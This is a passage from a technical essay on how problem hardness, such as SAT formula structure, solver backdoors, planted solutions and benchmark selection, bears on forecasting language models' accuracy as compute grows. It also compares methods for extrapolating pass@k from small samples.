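| 100 | 77% | 40% | 20% |

Each of these formulas can be solved by a chain of correct steps, without guessing. If the error rate per clause were constant, GPT-OSS's 93% accuracy at 20 clauses would imply 71% at 100. Its actual accuracy at 100 was 40%, so errors became more frequent in longer formulas, as they did in the tests of long calculations and chains of equalities described in the previous section.

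Llama seems to have been strongly biased towards answering "satisfiable". On a family of satisfiable formulas with ten clauses, its verdict was always correct, but only 1.7% of its answers included a valid assignment. An OLMo model was also correct every time on satisfiable formulas with 15 clauses, and it gave a valid assignment for 55% of them. The two models would have looked equally good if only their verdicts had been scored.

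### Formulas with the same density and different solver cost

Changing the density of random formulas changes how much work a solver must do, but it also changes the input length and the likely answer. A language model affected only by length could therefore seem to struggle on the same formulas that solvers do. Two studies from 2026 used Tseitin formulas to try to separate these effects, because the difficulty of these formulas for solvers depends on the structure of the graph they are built from.

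In a Tseitin formula, each link of the network is a variable, and each point has a constraint that fixes whether an odd or even number of its links are true. Every link touches two points, so adding up the number of true links at each point counts every true link twice, and the total must be even. If an odd number of points require an odd count, the total would have to be odd, so the formula has no solution.

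This argument takes a few lines, but resolution can't always express it compactly. Every resolution proof is exponentially long when the network is an expander, meaning that any large group of points has many links to the rest. If the network is instead a ladder, with two parallel rows of points joined by rungs, a solver can work along from one end and finish in polynomial time.

Jiang and Cai (2026) argue in *Beyond Clause Count* that the difficulty of proving a formula unsatisfiable helps explain why models fail. They gave models Tseitin formulas with matched numbers of clauses, built on different networks, and found that some families were substantially harder than others. They also found that models' overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one answer. They call the study preliminary.

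Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, points out that Jiang and Cai compared whole families of formulas, which also differed in number of variables, input length and clause length. Verma's experiment compared expander and ladder formulas of nearly equal size and density. The expander formulas have a density of 2.67 because three links meet at each point, and each point's constraint takes four clauses of three literals. The ladder formulas are slightly less dense because only two links meet at each corner.

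Verma first measured the conflict count (the number of dead ends it reaches) of Glucose, a modern SAT solver. The table gives medians over ten formulas.

| Variables (approximate) | Expander | Ladder | Random, density 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 11 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 16.5 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 25.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 43.5 |

At about 60 variables, expander formulas caused 51 times as many conflicts on average as ladder formulas. Expander formulas were also much harder for five other solvers from 36 variables upward.

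Verma then asked three non-reasoning models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, whether each formula was satisfiable. Each model received 60 formulas of every type in the table below, plus three others. Responses without a clear verdict counted as wrong.

| Type of formula | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density 3 | satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |
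| Expander | unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, density 6 | unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |

If solver cost predicted model failure, accuracy should have been higher on ladder formulas than on expander formulas. The difference was +20 percentage points for Llama 3.3, −32 for Llama 4 and +17 for Mistral Large 3. The pooled difference was +1.7 points, well within chance. Verma had specified in advance that at least two models should show a statistically clear gap of 20 points or more, and that accuracy should fall as conflict counts rose. Neither happened, and accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas was slightly higher when the solver met more conflicts.

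Density didn't predict accuracy well either. The random formulas at density 6 were the easiest unsatisfiable type for the solver, yet two of the three models got almost none of them right.

### How much the negative result rules out

The 51-fold gap comes from formulas larger than the ones the models attempted. The models were tested on expander and ladder formulas with about 10 to 24 variables. Over that range, the median conflict counts for the two types differ by a factor of only about 3.5, and both roughly quadruple. The exponential growth on expanders becomes visible only at larger sizes. From 24 to 60 variables, the expander median rises 49-fold, a hardness exponent of about 0.16, while the ladder median rises only 3.5-fold.

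Verma kept the formulas small because accuracy on larger ones would have been too close to the floor to measure, but the models were near the floor even on the small ones. Accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas is how often a model answered "unsatisfiable", and a coin flip would have matched or beaten nearly all of these scores. Llama 4 got every random satisfiable formula right and every random unsatisfiable one wrong, as it would have by always answering "satisfiable". If a model isn't solving the formulas, we shouldn't expect its mistakes to depend on how hard the formulas are to solve.

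Pairing formulas, as Zhang and colleagues do, would help here. Changing the requirement at one point of a Tseitin network from odd to even makes the formula satisfiable without changing the network or the density. A high paired score would show that a model can tell the two formulas apart, and we could then compare its scores on expanders and ladders.

Verma's experiment also accepted verdicts without evidence, and a correct verdict can rest on an invalid argument. An evaluator can ask for an assignment when a formula is satisfiable and for a proof when it isn't. The program that Arkoudas and Batzoglou used to check proofs also identifies the first serious error in each. They found that models often write a faulty step in a proof but reject the same step when given it in isolation.

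Tseitin formulas might not have the same order of difficulty for a model, even a strong one, as they do for the solver. As with XORSAT, a method that uses the parity constraints directly can avoid the long resolution proofs. A model could count the odd requirements, which takes about the same work on an expander as on a ladder. Random 3-SAT formulas have no known shortcut of this kind, so they are a better test of whether formulas that take a solver more search also take a model more.

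Like Verma, Jiang and Cai found that the shape of the network can matter when the number or density of clauses is nearly fixed. Llama 4's 32-point gap is too large to be chance. They disagree about whether the length of the shortest proof explains the differences. Verma's data don't support that explanation for these three models, but they can't rule it out for models that solve most of the formulas. Verma was the only author, and none of the studies described here is a replication by another group. The code and the results for each formula are public.

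### Effects of relabelling

Verma also tested whether models respond to how a formula is written. A pigeonhole formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. It has no solution, and resolution proofs of this are exponentially long. For each n from 3 to 7, Verma wrote one standard version and 15 others with the variables renamed and the clauses and literals shuffled. These changes don't affect the answer or the length of the shortest proof.

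Llama 3.3 got all five standard versions right but only 6.7% of the shuffled ones. Llama 4 got none of the standard versions right and 6.7% of the shuffled ones. Llama 3.3 had probably seen the standard layout in training and remembered the answer.

A further test only partially supported this explanation. Verma wrote satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas, and Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random formulas of the same size and density. Verma had decided in advance that the explanation required a difference of at least 25 percentage points, which Llama 3.3 did not reach. Llama 4 showed almost no difference.

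An evaluator who used only the standard versions would have concluded that Llama 3.3 could solve problems that are too hard for resolution. Shuffling the formulas is an easy way to catch this mistake, since a solver that searches systematically should need about the same amount of work on every version, apart from differences due to luck.

### Token use and solver cost

Verma found no consistent sign that models reason for longer on formulas that are harder for a solver. Llama 3.3 used a median of 555 tokens on expander formulas and 557 on ladder formulas. Llama 4 used fewer tokens on expanders, and Mistral Large 3 showed no clear difference.

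Nemotron 3 Ultra was the only reasoning model with enough usable answers. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it used a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, the opposite of the solver's ordering. On new and larger formulas with a limit of 32,768 tokens, the medians were 19,976 on expanders and 17,889 on ladders. This order matched the solver's, but with only 24 usable answers for each type, the difference could be due to chance.

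Nemotron used the most tokens on the random formulas at density 6. With the lower token limit, all 28 responses that contained a verdict had reached it, and only 3.6% of its answers on these formulas were correct. These formulas are long, with 144 clauses at 24 variables compared with 64 for an expander. A model may have to write out many of the clauses at every step, whereas a solver reads them with very little computation.

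We can estimate where a difference in token use should appear. Suppose a model imitated the solver and wrote 100 tokens for each dead end. At 24 variables, it would need about 11,300 tokens for a median expander formula and 3,300 for a ladder. At 60 variables, it would need about 555,000 for the expander and 11,700 for the ladder. Nemotron's budgets were far too small for the comparison at 60 variables, but the ten million tokens per attempt that AISI has given models on other benchmarks would be enough.

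### Results from newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. They used nine kinds of puzzle, among them satisfiability, graph coloring and sudoku, and checked every answer with a program. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy, and progress on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

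The abrupt falls that Utsho and colleagues interpret as a sign of brittle pattern matching could also come from an algorithm with a fixed budget. They assume that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, but a solver that needs 2^N steps for N variables and has a budget of 2^20 steps solves every formula with 20 variables and none with 21. A constant error rate per step can also produce a steep fall, as in the earlier example of the Tower of Hanoi, which is one of their nine puzzles.

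A transformer can in principle carry out the search. Verma cites a 2025 construction of one that decides 3-SAT by writing out its guesses, deductions and backtracking. A trained model might still do the search badly. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are no longer the leading models, so the problem sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what models could solve at the end of 2026.

### The missing experiment

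None of these studies measured how a strong model's accuracy on random 3-SAT rises with its budget at several sizes and densities, which a forecaster would need to fit a hardness exponent to a language model. Balachandran and colleagues came closest, but they sampled only five attempts at each 3-SAT formula. They tested larger budgets on a different NP-hard task, finding the shortest tour through a set of points. With up to 256 attempts and a perfect checker, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on a set of easier tours and hardly changed on a set of harder ones. The second result could be explained by success rates per attempt that were either far below 1/256 or zero.

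The experiment on 3-SAT could use one model and random formulas with, say, 50, 75 and 100 variables, all known to be satisfiable. The model would have to return an assignment that a program could check, without using a solver or running code. For each size, the evaluator would raise the budget until the model solved half the formulas.

Suppose the required budget is 20,000 tokens at 50 variables, 80,000 at 75 and 320,000 at 100. The budget doubles twice with every 25 variables added, so the hardness exponent is 2/25, or 0.08, and a tenfold increase in budget adds about 42 variables. If the budget instead grew with the square of the number of variables, it would be 45,000 tokens at 75 variables and 80,000 at 100.

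Testing only 50 and 75 variables would not distinguish exponential growth from a power law, because a token count proportional to N^3.4 also quadruples between those sizes. The predictions differ clearly only at 100 variables, where the power law gives about 214,000 tokens and exponential growth gives 320,000. The test would need enough formulas at each size to detect that difference, and token limits high enough that few runs reach them.

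The evaluator should also raise the budget in two ways, by allowing longer reasoning and by allowing more attempts. Restarts reduce DPLL's exponent at density 3.5 from 0.035 to 0.011, so the two ways of using compute could also give a model different exponents. A solver's exponent is larger near the threshold than at density 3.5, and repeating the measurements at both densities would test whether the same is true of a model. If it is, a forecaster could use solver runs to judge which formulas models will still fail to solve as budgets grow. If the model's exponents at the two densities were about equal, the compute it needs would depend mainly on something else, such as the number of clauses it has to process.

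## How real benchmarks differ from random problems

Unlike a random 3-SAT formula, a competition math problem or a software fault has no clause density, so a forecaster can't say how far it is from a threshold. To apply the theory to these problems, the forecaster needs another measure of hardness, preferably one available before the compute-heavy runs.

### Success rates, tokens, human time and search depth

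Success rate per attempt is the most direct measure of a problem's hardness, because it determines pass@k for any k when attempts are independent. But rates below about 0.001 take thousands of attempts to measure, and a forecast is supposed to avoid that much sampling. The rate is also specific to one model. Agarwal and colleagues rated the difficulty of questions from AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by accuracy averaged over eight models. On the harder half, QwQ-32B was right 58% of the time and DAPO-32B only 5%, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

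An evaluator can count tokens even when every attempt fails. Agarwal and colleagues found that questions with lower average accuracy also took more tokens on average, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. This pattern doesn't hold for questions that are far too hard for a model, as in the network puzzles where outputs got shorter as the search got deeper. A high token count can also mean that one attempt has gone wrong. On the easier half of the questions, all eight models were less accurate in their long attempts than in their short ones. DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 95% in its short attempts and 72% in its long ones.

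Human completion time, which METR uses for its time horizons, doesn't depend on any model. But it is only loosely related to the compute an agent needs, partly because people and computers are slow at different things. A person who makes one move every two seconds needs more than two hours for a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi, although a simple rule gives every move. Nobody can measure human completion time for a question that no person has solved.

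Search depth, such as the lookahead in the network puzzles, is closer to what makes random formulas hard. We can calculate it only when we know the network of possible steps, as we do for some puzzles and databases but not for most exam questions.

### Search depth in real graphs and proofs

A benchmark's difficulty labels may have little relation to how much search its problems require. Rameshkumar and colleagues examined NLGraph, a set of network problems whose "hard" category contains the networks with the most points. Any two points in these networks have at least a 30% chance of a direct link, so most pairs are only one or two links apart. The average lookahead is at most about 1.8, so the extra points make the input longer but hardly deepen the search. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% on these problems and R1 scored 96%.

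Rameshkumar and colleagues then measured lookahead in several large real networks, including databases of facts and a network of scientific citations. In a database drawn from Wikidata, and in 24 other datasets combined, about 99% of pairs of points had a lookahead of 100 or less. The models had stayed accurate at finding paths up to about that depth, which covers nearly all these pairs. Some questions are much deeper. In another version of Wikidata, counting the asteroids found between two particular ones would take 177 steps.

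Proofs came closer to the limit of what the models could handle. When the researchers rewrote their artificial networks as English statements and asked for the next step of a proof, accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, half were longer than about 16 lines and a quarter longer than about 32.

The number of lines in a proof is only a rough substitute for lookahead, because even a very long proof requires no search if each line follows obviously from the one before. The researchers also altered single lines in real proofs and asked models to find the errors. Accuracy again fell sharply with length, but the data were noisy and the models sometimes reported errors in unaltered proofs. For the networks, the percentiles describe random pairs of points, which may be quite different from the pairs people ask about.

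If we take the percentiles at face value, doubling the lookahead a model can handle would improve its scores by very different amounts on the two kinds of benchmark. Going from 100 to 200 would add at most one percentage point on questions drawn from the Wikidata network, while going from 16 to 32 would add about 25 points on questions drawn from the proofs.

### Industrial formulas with millions of variables

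The number of variables is an even less reliable measure of hardness. Kilby, Slaney and colleagues (2005) noted in *Backbones and Backdoors in Satisfiability* that solvers could typically handle random 3-SAT formulas with only a few hundred variables. Yet Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) had already reported in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* that solvers were handling practical formulas with up to a million variables and five million clauses. These came from planning and from model checking, which tests whether a hardware or software design can reach a faulty state. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) reported in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* that solvers easily handled industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables.

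Williams and colleagues proposed an explanation they called backdoors. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once set correctly, lets a fast simplification procedure solve the rest of the formula without guessing. In a planning problem, for example, the variables that describe actions determine many of the others, which only record the consequences. The researchers ran a randomized solver on five satisfiable formulas and recorded the fewest variables it had to set before simplification found a solution.

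| Formula | Variables | Clauses per variable | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics planning | 6,783 | 64.5 | 12 |
| Adder circuit | 8,704 | 3.7 | 53 |
| Processor pipeline | 7,736 | 3.4 | 23 |
| Latin square, order 30 | 1,235 | 6.9 | 14 |
| Latin square, order 35 | 1,597 | 6.7 | 15 |

The logistics formula has 64.5 clauses per variable, a density at which a large random 3-SAT formula would have no solution. Its clauses vary in length, so the comparison with the random 3-SAT threshold of 4.267 is loose, but density doesn't measure its difficulty. Twelve of its variables have only 4,096 combinations of values, and setting them to the right combination makes the rest of the formula easy to solve.

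The solver must still find the right twelve variables, and it can't try all of the about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783. Practical solvers use rules of thumb, such as branching on the variable that simplifies the formula most. Suppose such a rule picks a backdoor variable half the time and the solver gives it the right value half the time. A run then makes 12 good choices in a row with probability 1/4^12, or about once in 17 million runs. If the backdoor has log₂ N variables, the expected number of runs is 4^(log₂ N), or N².

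This is polynomial, and Williams and colleagues proved a general version of this result for solvers that restart. They also proved that small backdoors produce the heavy-tailed running times that make restarts useful.

Random formulas have no such shortcut. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) cites a proof by Interian that, for certain natural algorithms, the backdoors of random 3-SAT formulas grow in proportion to the number of variables. The smallest backdoors that Kilby and colleagues found in random formulas with 100 variables averaged 4.6 variables. At the same proportion, a random formula as large as the logistics one would have a backdoor of about 312 variables, with 2^312 combinations of values.

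Backdoors are more useful for explaining why a solver did well than for predicting how much work it will do. On satisfiable random formulas with 100 to 225 variables, Kilby and colleagues found almost no correlation between backdoor size and the solver's work. Size was a better predictor for strong backdoors, a stricter kind that leaves an easy formula whatever values its variables take, and so also works when there is no solution. On unsatisfiable formulas with 50 variables, the size of the smallest strong backdoor accounted for 54% of the variation in the logarithm of the solver's work. But searching for one by testing every set of three variables among 50 can take about 157,000 solver runs, far more work than solving the formula once.

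### Treewidth and community structure

Some large formulas are easy to solve because their constraints are local. Suppose the variables lie in a row and every clause involves only variables within a stretch of ten. A program can move along the row and store only which combinations of values for the last ten variables are still possible. There are at most 1,024 combinations, so a formula with a million variables takes about a billion steps.

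Treewidth generalizes this idea. It measures how far a formula's network of variables is from a tree, where two variables are linked if they share a clause. The program's running time grows exponentially with treewidth but only linearly with the number of variables. The ladder-shaped Tseitin formulas in the language-model tests had low treewidth, while the treewidth of typical random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold is proportional to N.

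Many industrial formulas don't have low treewidth, so low treewidth can't fully explain the success of industrial solvers. In *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks*, Mateescu (2011) found that solvers do far better on formulas from a 2009 competition than the treewidth bound suggests. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) likewise concludes that treewidth alone can't explain how fast CDCL solvers are on model-checking formulas.

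Researchers have also studied community structure, in which variables form groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. Industrial formulas have more of it than random ones, and it correlates with solver performance. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proved that solving formulas with good community structure is still NP-hard in the worst case. The 2026 study reports that measures of groups within groups track running time more closely, although the proofs behind them rely on unrealistic assumptions. No single measurement yet predicts the hardness of industrial formulas the way density does for random ones.

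### Planted answers

Many puzzles have a solution because their author started from one, a method researchers call planting. For example, erasing some entries from a finished Latin square leaves a puzzle with at least one solution. To plant a solution in random 3-SAT, a program picks a hidden assignment and keeps only the random clauses it satisfies. The formula then has a solution at any density, even far above 4.267.

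Planting makes formulas with more solutions more likely to appear. The program is 1,000 times as likely to produce a given formula with 1,000 solutions as a given formula with one, because any of the 1,000 could have been the hidden assignment.

Planting a solution also leaves clues to it in the formula. A satisfied clause has one of seven patterns of true and false literals, and any given literal is true in four of them. Each appearance of a variable therefore points to its hidden value with probability 4/7. A majority vote among a variable's appearances is right about 70% of the time at density 4.27, where it appears about 13 times, and more than 99% of the time at density 100, where it appears about 300 times. A dense planted formula is therefore easy to solve, whereas standard solvers need exponential time to refute an ordinary random formula of the same density.

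A more carefully written program can hide the answer better. Suppose three quarters of the clauses have exactly one true literal and the rest have three. Each literal is then true half the time, so the majority vote is no better than a coin flip. Any two literals in a clause also agree half the time, so comparing pairs doesn't help either. But every clause has an odd number of true literals. A solver built to use this can turn each clause into an XORSAT equation and find the hidden assignment by Gaussian elimination.

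Formulas from the two programs can have the same size and density but differ greatly in hardness. Those from the second are easy for anyone who knows how the author made them. Something similar may happen when an author writes a math problem around a trick. A model that recognizes the trick can solve the problem in a few lines, while one that doesn't may face a long search. Training on similar problems could suddenly raise the success rate without more test-time compute.

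### Questions that survive selection

Benchmark authors need an answer key, so they usually keep only questions that somebody could solve. This can remove the problems with the lowest success rates, which determine how accuracy changes at large compute budgets.

Suppose the success rates for all questions in a field follow the Beta(1/2, 1) distribution from the earlier section on accuracy curves, and that the benchmark's writers couldn't solve, and so left out, exactly the questions on which the model's success rate is below 0.001. This removes only 3.2% of the questions. After 1,000 attempts per question, the model still hasn't solved about 0.5% of the benchmark, compared with 2.8% of the field. After 10,000 attempts, it has solved almost all of the benchmark but still hasn't solved 0.9% of the field. People and models don't find exactly the same questions hard, so the real cutoff would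 be less sharp, but a forecast from the benchmark would still be too optimistic for unsolved problems.

Some authors also drop the questions that a current model already answers. Suppose the model has a 50% success rate on half the candidate questions and a 1% success rate on the other half, and every question it gets right in one attempt is dropped. Its score on the remaining questions is zero by construction. On a second attempt it would score about 17%, because it failed many of the easier questions by chance. With ten new attempts per question it would score 40%. An evaluator who compared these scores with the initial zero would attribute the whole gain to extra compute, when part of it came from the selection.

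### Predicting a solver's running time

No single measurement works for every kind of formula, so some researchers have combined many. An empirical hardness model uses quickly computed features of an instance to predict how long a particular solver will take on it. Kevin Leyton-Brown and colleagues introduced these models in 2002 for auctions in which people bid on combinations of items and the solver must find the most valuable set of compatible bids.

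Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, describe the procedure for satisfiability. They collect formulas of the kind they expect to meet, compute each one's features and time the solver on it. They then fit a formula of the form

log(running time) ≈ w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where each φ is a feature or the product of two features, and the weights w come from the data. The logarithm is important because running times vary by many factors of ten.

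The features include size, density and the results of short trial runs. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (2015) mentions the progress of brief local searches and Donald Knuth's estimate of search-tree size. To compute Knuth's estimate, a program makes random guesses until it reaches a contradiction. If it made 20 guesses, the estimate is 2^20 branches. Single estimates vary widely, but their average over many trials converges on the true number.

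SATzilla fits one such model to each of several solvers and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. It won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition, on formulas that the organizers had chosen independently.

*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) tested several prediction methods on 11 algorithms and 35 sets of instances. MiniSAT's running times on a mixture of competition formulas varied by almost six orders of magnitude. The best method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts instances by their features. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about three. The table gives its typical error with only the features that take almost no time to compute, such as size, and with all 138.

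| Formulas | Solver | Error, simplest features | Error, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | MiniSAT | 6.6 times | 2.3 times |
| Industrial | MiniSAT | 8.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Hardware verification | MiniSAT | 13 times | 1.5 times |
| Random, satisfiable | tnm (local search) | 11 times | 7.6 times |

Structure improved the predictions most for the hardware formulas. Some of the error in predicting local search must be due to chance. If a program's running time on one formula follows an exponential distribution, as Walksat's usually does, even a perfect model would typically mispredict a single run's time by a factor of 3.6.

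### How well the predictions carry over

These errors come from cross-validation, in which the researchers split each set of formulas, fitted the model to one part and tested it on the rest. Because the test formulas came from the same sources as the training formulas, the results don't show how well a model fitted to hardware formulas would predict running times on planning problems.

SATzilla's medals are better evidence, because its developers didn't choose the formulas. But SATzilla only has to pick a good solver. If it predicts 10 seconds for one solver and 100 for another, and the true times are 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, it still picks the right one. A forecaster who needed the actual runtime would be off by a factor of 100.

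Some methods failed badly on unusual instances. Hutter and colleagues report that on a diverse set of optimization problems, a few predictions from the kind of regression SATzilla used were wrong by a factor with millions of digits. Random forests avoided such errors because each prediction is an average of values from the training data. For the same reason, they can't predict a time longer than any in those data. Hutter and colleagues stopped each run after an hour and, in their main tests, counted unfinished runs as taking exactly an hour. A random forest fitted to those data would predict at most an hour for a formula that needs a year. Hutter and colleagues later improved the predictions by treating the hour as a lower limit on an unfinished run's time. Forecasters working with capped token budgets should treat the cap the same way.

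Learning from random formulas may not prepare a predictor for industrial ones. Graph neural networks take a formula's network of variables and clauses as input, and developers often train them on random formulas because these are easy to generate. In *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether such a network could in principle tell a formula's literals apart well enough to give each the right value. It usually could for random formulas. For industrial and hand-made ones, it often needed more rounds of computation, and sometimes it couldn't at all.

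These models are still the closest working precedent for forecasting a language model's compute from the features of a question. A similar model for benchmark questions could combine human time, input length, tokens used in short runs and early success rates. Its developers would need to fit it to some benchmarks and test it on others. They would also have less data than solver researchers do, because many AI benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, and AIME has 15 per exam.

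### When the model can use tools

A model that can run code can translate a problem into clauses and pass them to a SAT solver instead of doing the search itself. The number of tokens needed to write the program may hardly grow with the size of the problem, but the computer time needed to run it grows as it would for anyone else using the same solver.

Rameshkumar and colleagues point out that models can write programs for the four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. A few lines of code can generate every move for the Tower of Hanoi. At 100 million moves per second, 30 disks take about 11 seconds and 40 take about three hours. Using a program raises the limit from around a dozen disks to around 40, but each extra disk still doubles the time.

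With 3-SAT, too, extra time for a given solver has the same effect whichever model wrote the program. But a better model might choose a better solver, such as survey propagation instead of DPLL, and gain far more than it would from extra time.

Mistakes in translation also limit accuracy. If a model copies out 427 clauses with an error rate of one in a thousand, it gets all of them right only 65% of the time. A script that reads the clauses from a file avoids these copying errors. When the solver returns an assignment, the model can check it against the original question, but if the solver reports that a mistranslated formula has no solution, the model can't detect the mistake from that result.

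Suppose the translation is right with probability q on each attempt, and the solver can finish 60% of the questions within its time limit. With more attempts, accuracy rises towards 60% but no further, because translating the remaining questions again doesn't make them easier for the solver. A chart of accuracy against tokens would show a plateau, even though a longer time limit for the solver might raise accuracy. An evaluator therefore has to record solver time as well as tokens and vary the two separately.

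Hardness theory is most directly useful in these cases, because researchers have already measured the program that does the search. A forecaster could apply an empirical hardness model to the formulas the language model writes. But many questions have no obvious translation. Rameshkumar and colleagues note that proofs in ordinary language are hard to solve with a program, and for an open-ended task the forecaster may not know in advance what program the model will write.

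## Predicting large-budget results from small samples

Few benchmark questions have measurable features, like a formula's density, that predict how much compute they will need, so a forecaster usually has only the model's successes and failures over a limited number of attempts. Measuring pass@10,000 directly on 128 problems takes 1.28 million attempts. With a total budget of 10,000 attempts, each problem gets 78, and the standard estimator gives pass@k only up to k = 78. Any estimate of pass@1,000 then depends on an assumption about the problems the model hasn't solved yet.

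### Extending a straight line

The simplest method is to calculate pass@k for every k the data allow, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them. Researchers have done this in two ways. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, test a line through the logarithm of pass@k, which gives

pass@k ≈ C × k^s.

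Schaeffer and colleagues instead draw the line through the logarithm of −log(pass@k), which gives

pass@k ≈ exp(−A × k^(−b)).

Suppose a model solves 30% of a benchmark in 10 attempts and 60% in 100. The first formula doubles the score with each tenfold increase in attempts, so it predicts an impossible 120% at 1,000. The second can't exceed 100%, and it predicts 81% at 1,000 attempts and 91% at 10,000.

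Kazdan and colleagues raise four objections to fitting a line. The estimates for different k come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent data points. They also differ in precision, but ordinary least squares weights them equally. Some benchmarks don't follow a power law, and those that do may follow it only at large k.

The last objection applies to both formulas. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2. This share falls from 90% at one attempt to 14% at ten, and a power law through those two points predicts 0.4% at 1,000. The true share is 2.6%, nearly all of it from the second term, which shrinks slowly and was hard to see in the early data.

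### Fitting the distribution of success rates

The power law comes from the distribution of success rates near zero, so Schaeffer and colleagues also tried estimating that distribution first. If f(p) is the fitted density, the forecast is

pass@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp,

with p running from 0 to 1. Their curves for f have three parameters. One sets the highest success rate on the benchmark, because a weak model may have no problem with a rate above 0.1 or even 0.01.

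Success rates are harder to estimate for problems that the model never solved. After n attempts without a success, the true rate is probably below about 1/n, but it could be anywhere in that range. Schaeffer and colleagues put all these problems in the lowest bin and choose the curve that best matches the share of problems in each bin. The data determine only how many problems are in the lowest bin, so their spread within it depends on the chosen family of curves.

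On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight line's. Matching that accuracy with the straight line took roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much compute.

### The beta-binomial fit

Kazdan and colleagues found that the binned method puts too much weight on very low success rates. They skip the bins and fit the counts directly. If success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the probability of s successes in n attempts at a problem is

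C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n, and B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The forecaster multiplies these probabilities over all the problems and finds the α and β that make the product largest. The forecast is then

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

The beta distribution that matches the benchmark's scores of 30% at 10 attempts and 60% at 100 predicts 79% at 1,000 attempts and 89% at 10,000.

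Kazdan and colleagues also give more attempts to the hard problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. After its first success, a problem gets no more attempts until every other problem has a success. If the budget is 10,000 attempts and 100 of 128 problems need ten attempts each on average to get a first success, 9,000 attempts remain for the other 28. Each of those gets about 320 attempts, compared with 78 under an even split.

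Extra attempts at easy problems barely improve a forecast of pass@1,000, because a model with a success rate of 0.25 or 0.75 will almost certainly solve the problem within a thousand attempts. For a simpler estimator of pass@k, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the ideal number of attempts at a problem with success rate p is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1). This is largest when p = 1/(2k), so a forecast of pass@1,000 gains most from attempts at problems with success rates near 1 in 2,000.

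### The test against 10,000 attempts

Kazdan and colleagues compared the three methods on programming problems from Code Contests, math problems from MATH and harmful requests from AdvBench. Earlier studies had recorded 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems per set, which gave a good estimate of the true curve. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per problem on average.

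The beta-binomial forecasts were closest to the true curve across models and datasets. The binned fit consistently underestimated scores at large k. The straight line often predicted scores above 100%, which the researchers cut to 100% before measuring the error. Only the first of the two line formulas can exceed 100%, so the test provides little evidence about the second.

In a synthetic test, the methods had 256 attempts across 64 problems, whose success rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The typical error at 1,000 attempts was about 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial fit and 17 for the binned fit. Concentrating attempts on hard problems reduced these errors to about 0.2 and 5 points. The test favored the beta-binomial fit because a uniform distribution is a beta distribution with α = β = 1.

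In another synthetic benchmark, half the problems had a success rate of 0.3 and half were impossible, so the true score levels off at 50%. When attempts were spread evenly, the forecast stayed too high because the fit didn't separate impossible problems from hard ones. The forecast approached the true value much faster when the impossible problems got most of the attempts. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues couldn't separate the benefit of this sampling rule from that of the better fit.

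### What small samples hide

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two problems, one with a success rate of 10^(−3) and the other 10^(−9). The model will fail every attempt at the first problem 90% of the time, and every attempt at the second almost always. After 10,000 attempts at each, it has a 99.995% chance of having solved the first and a 0.001% chance of having solved the second.

An evaluator is more likely to see some successes on a larger benchmark. Among 1,000 problems of the first kind, about 95 would be solved at least once in 100 attempts each. With only ten such problems, there is a 37% chance that none would be solved.

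More problems can't always make up for too few attempts. In one hypothetical benchmark, the model has a success rate of 0.25 on half the problems and 0.75 on the other half. In another, it never solves an eighth of the problems, always solves another eighth, and has a success rate of 0.5 on the rest. After three attempts at each problem, the expected results are the same for both benchmarks: 22% of problems never solved, 28% solved once, 28% solved twice and 22% solved every time. After 100 attempts at each problem, the model will on average have solved practically all of the first benchmark but only 87.5% of the second.

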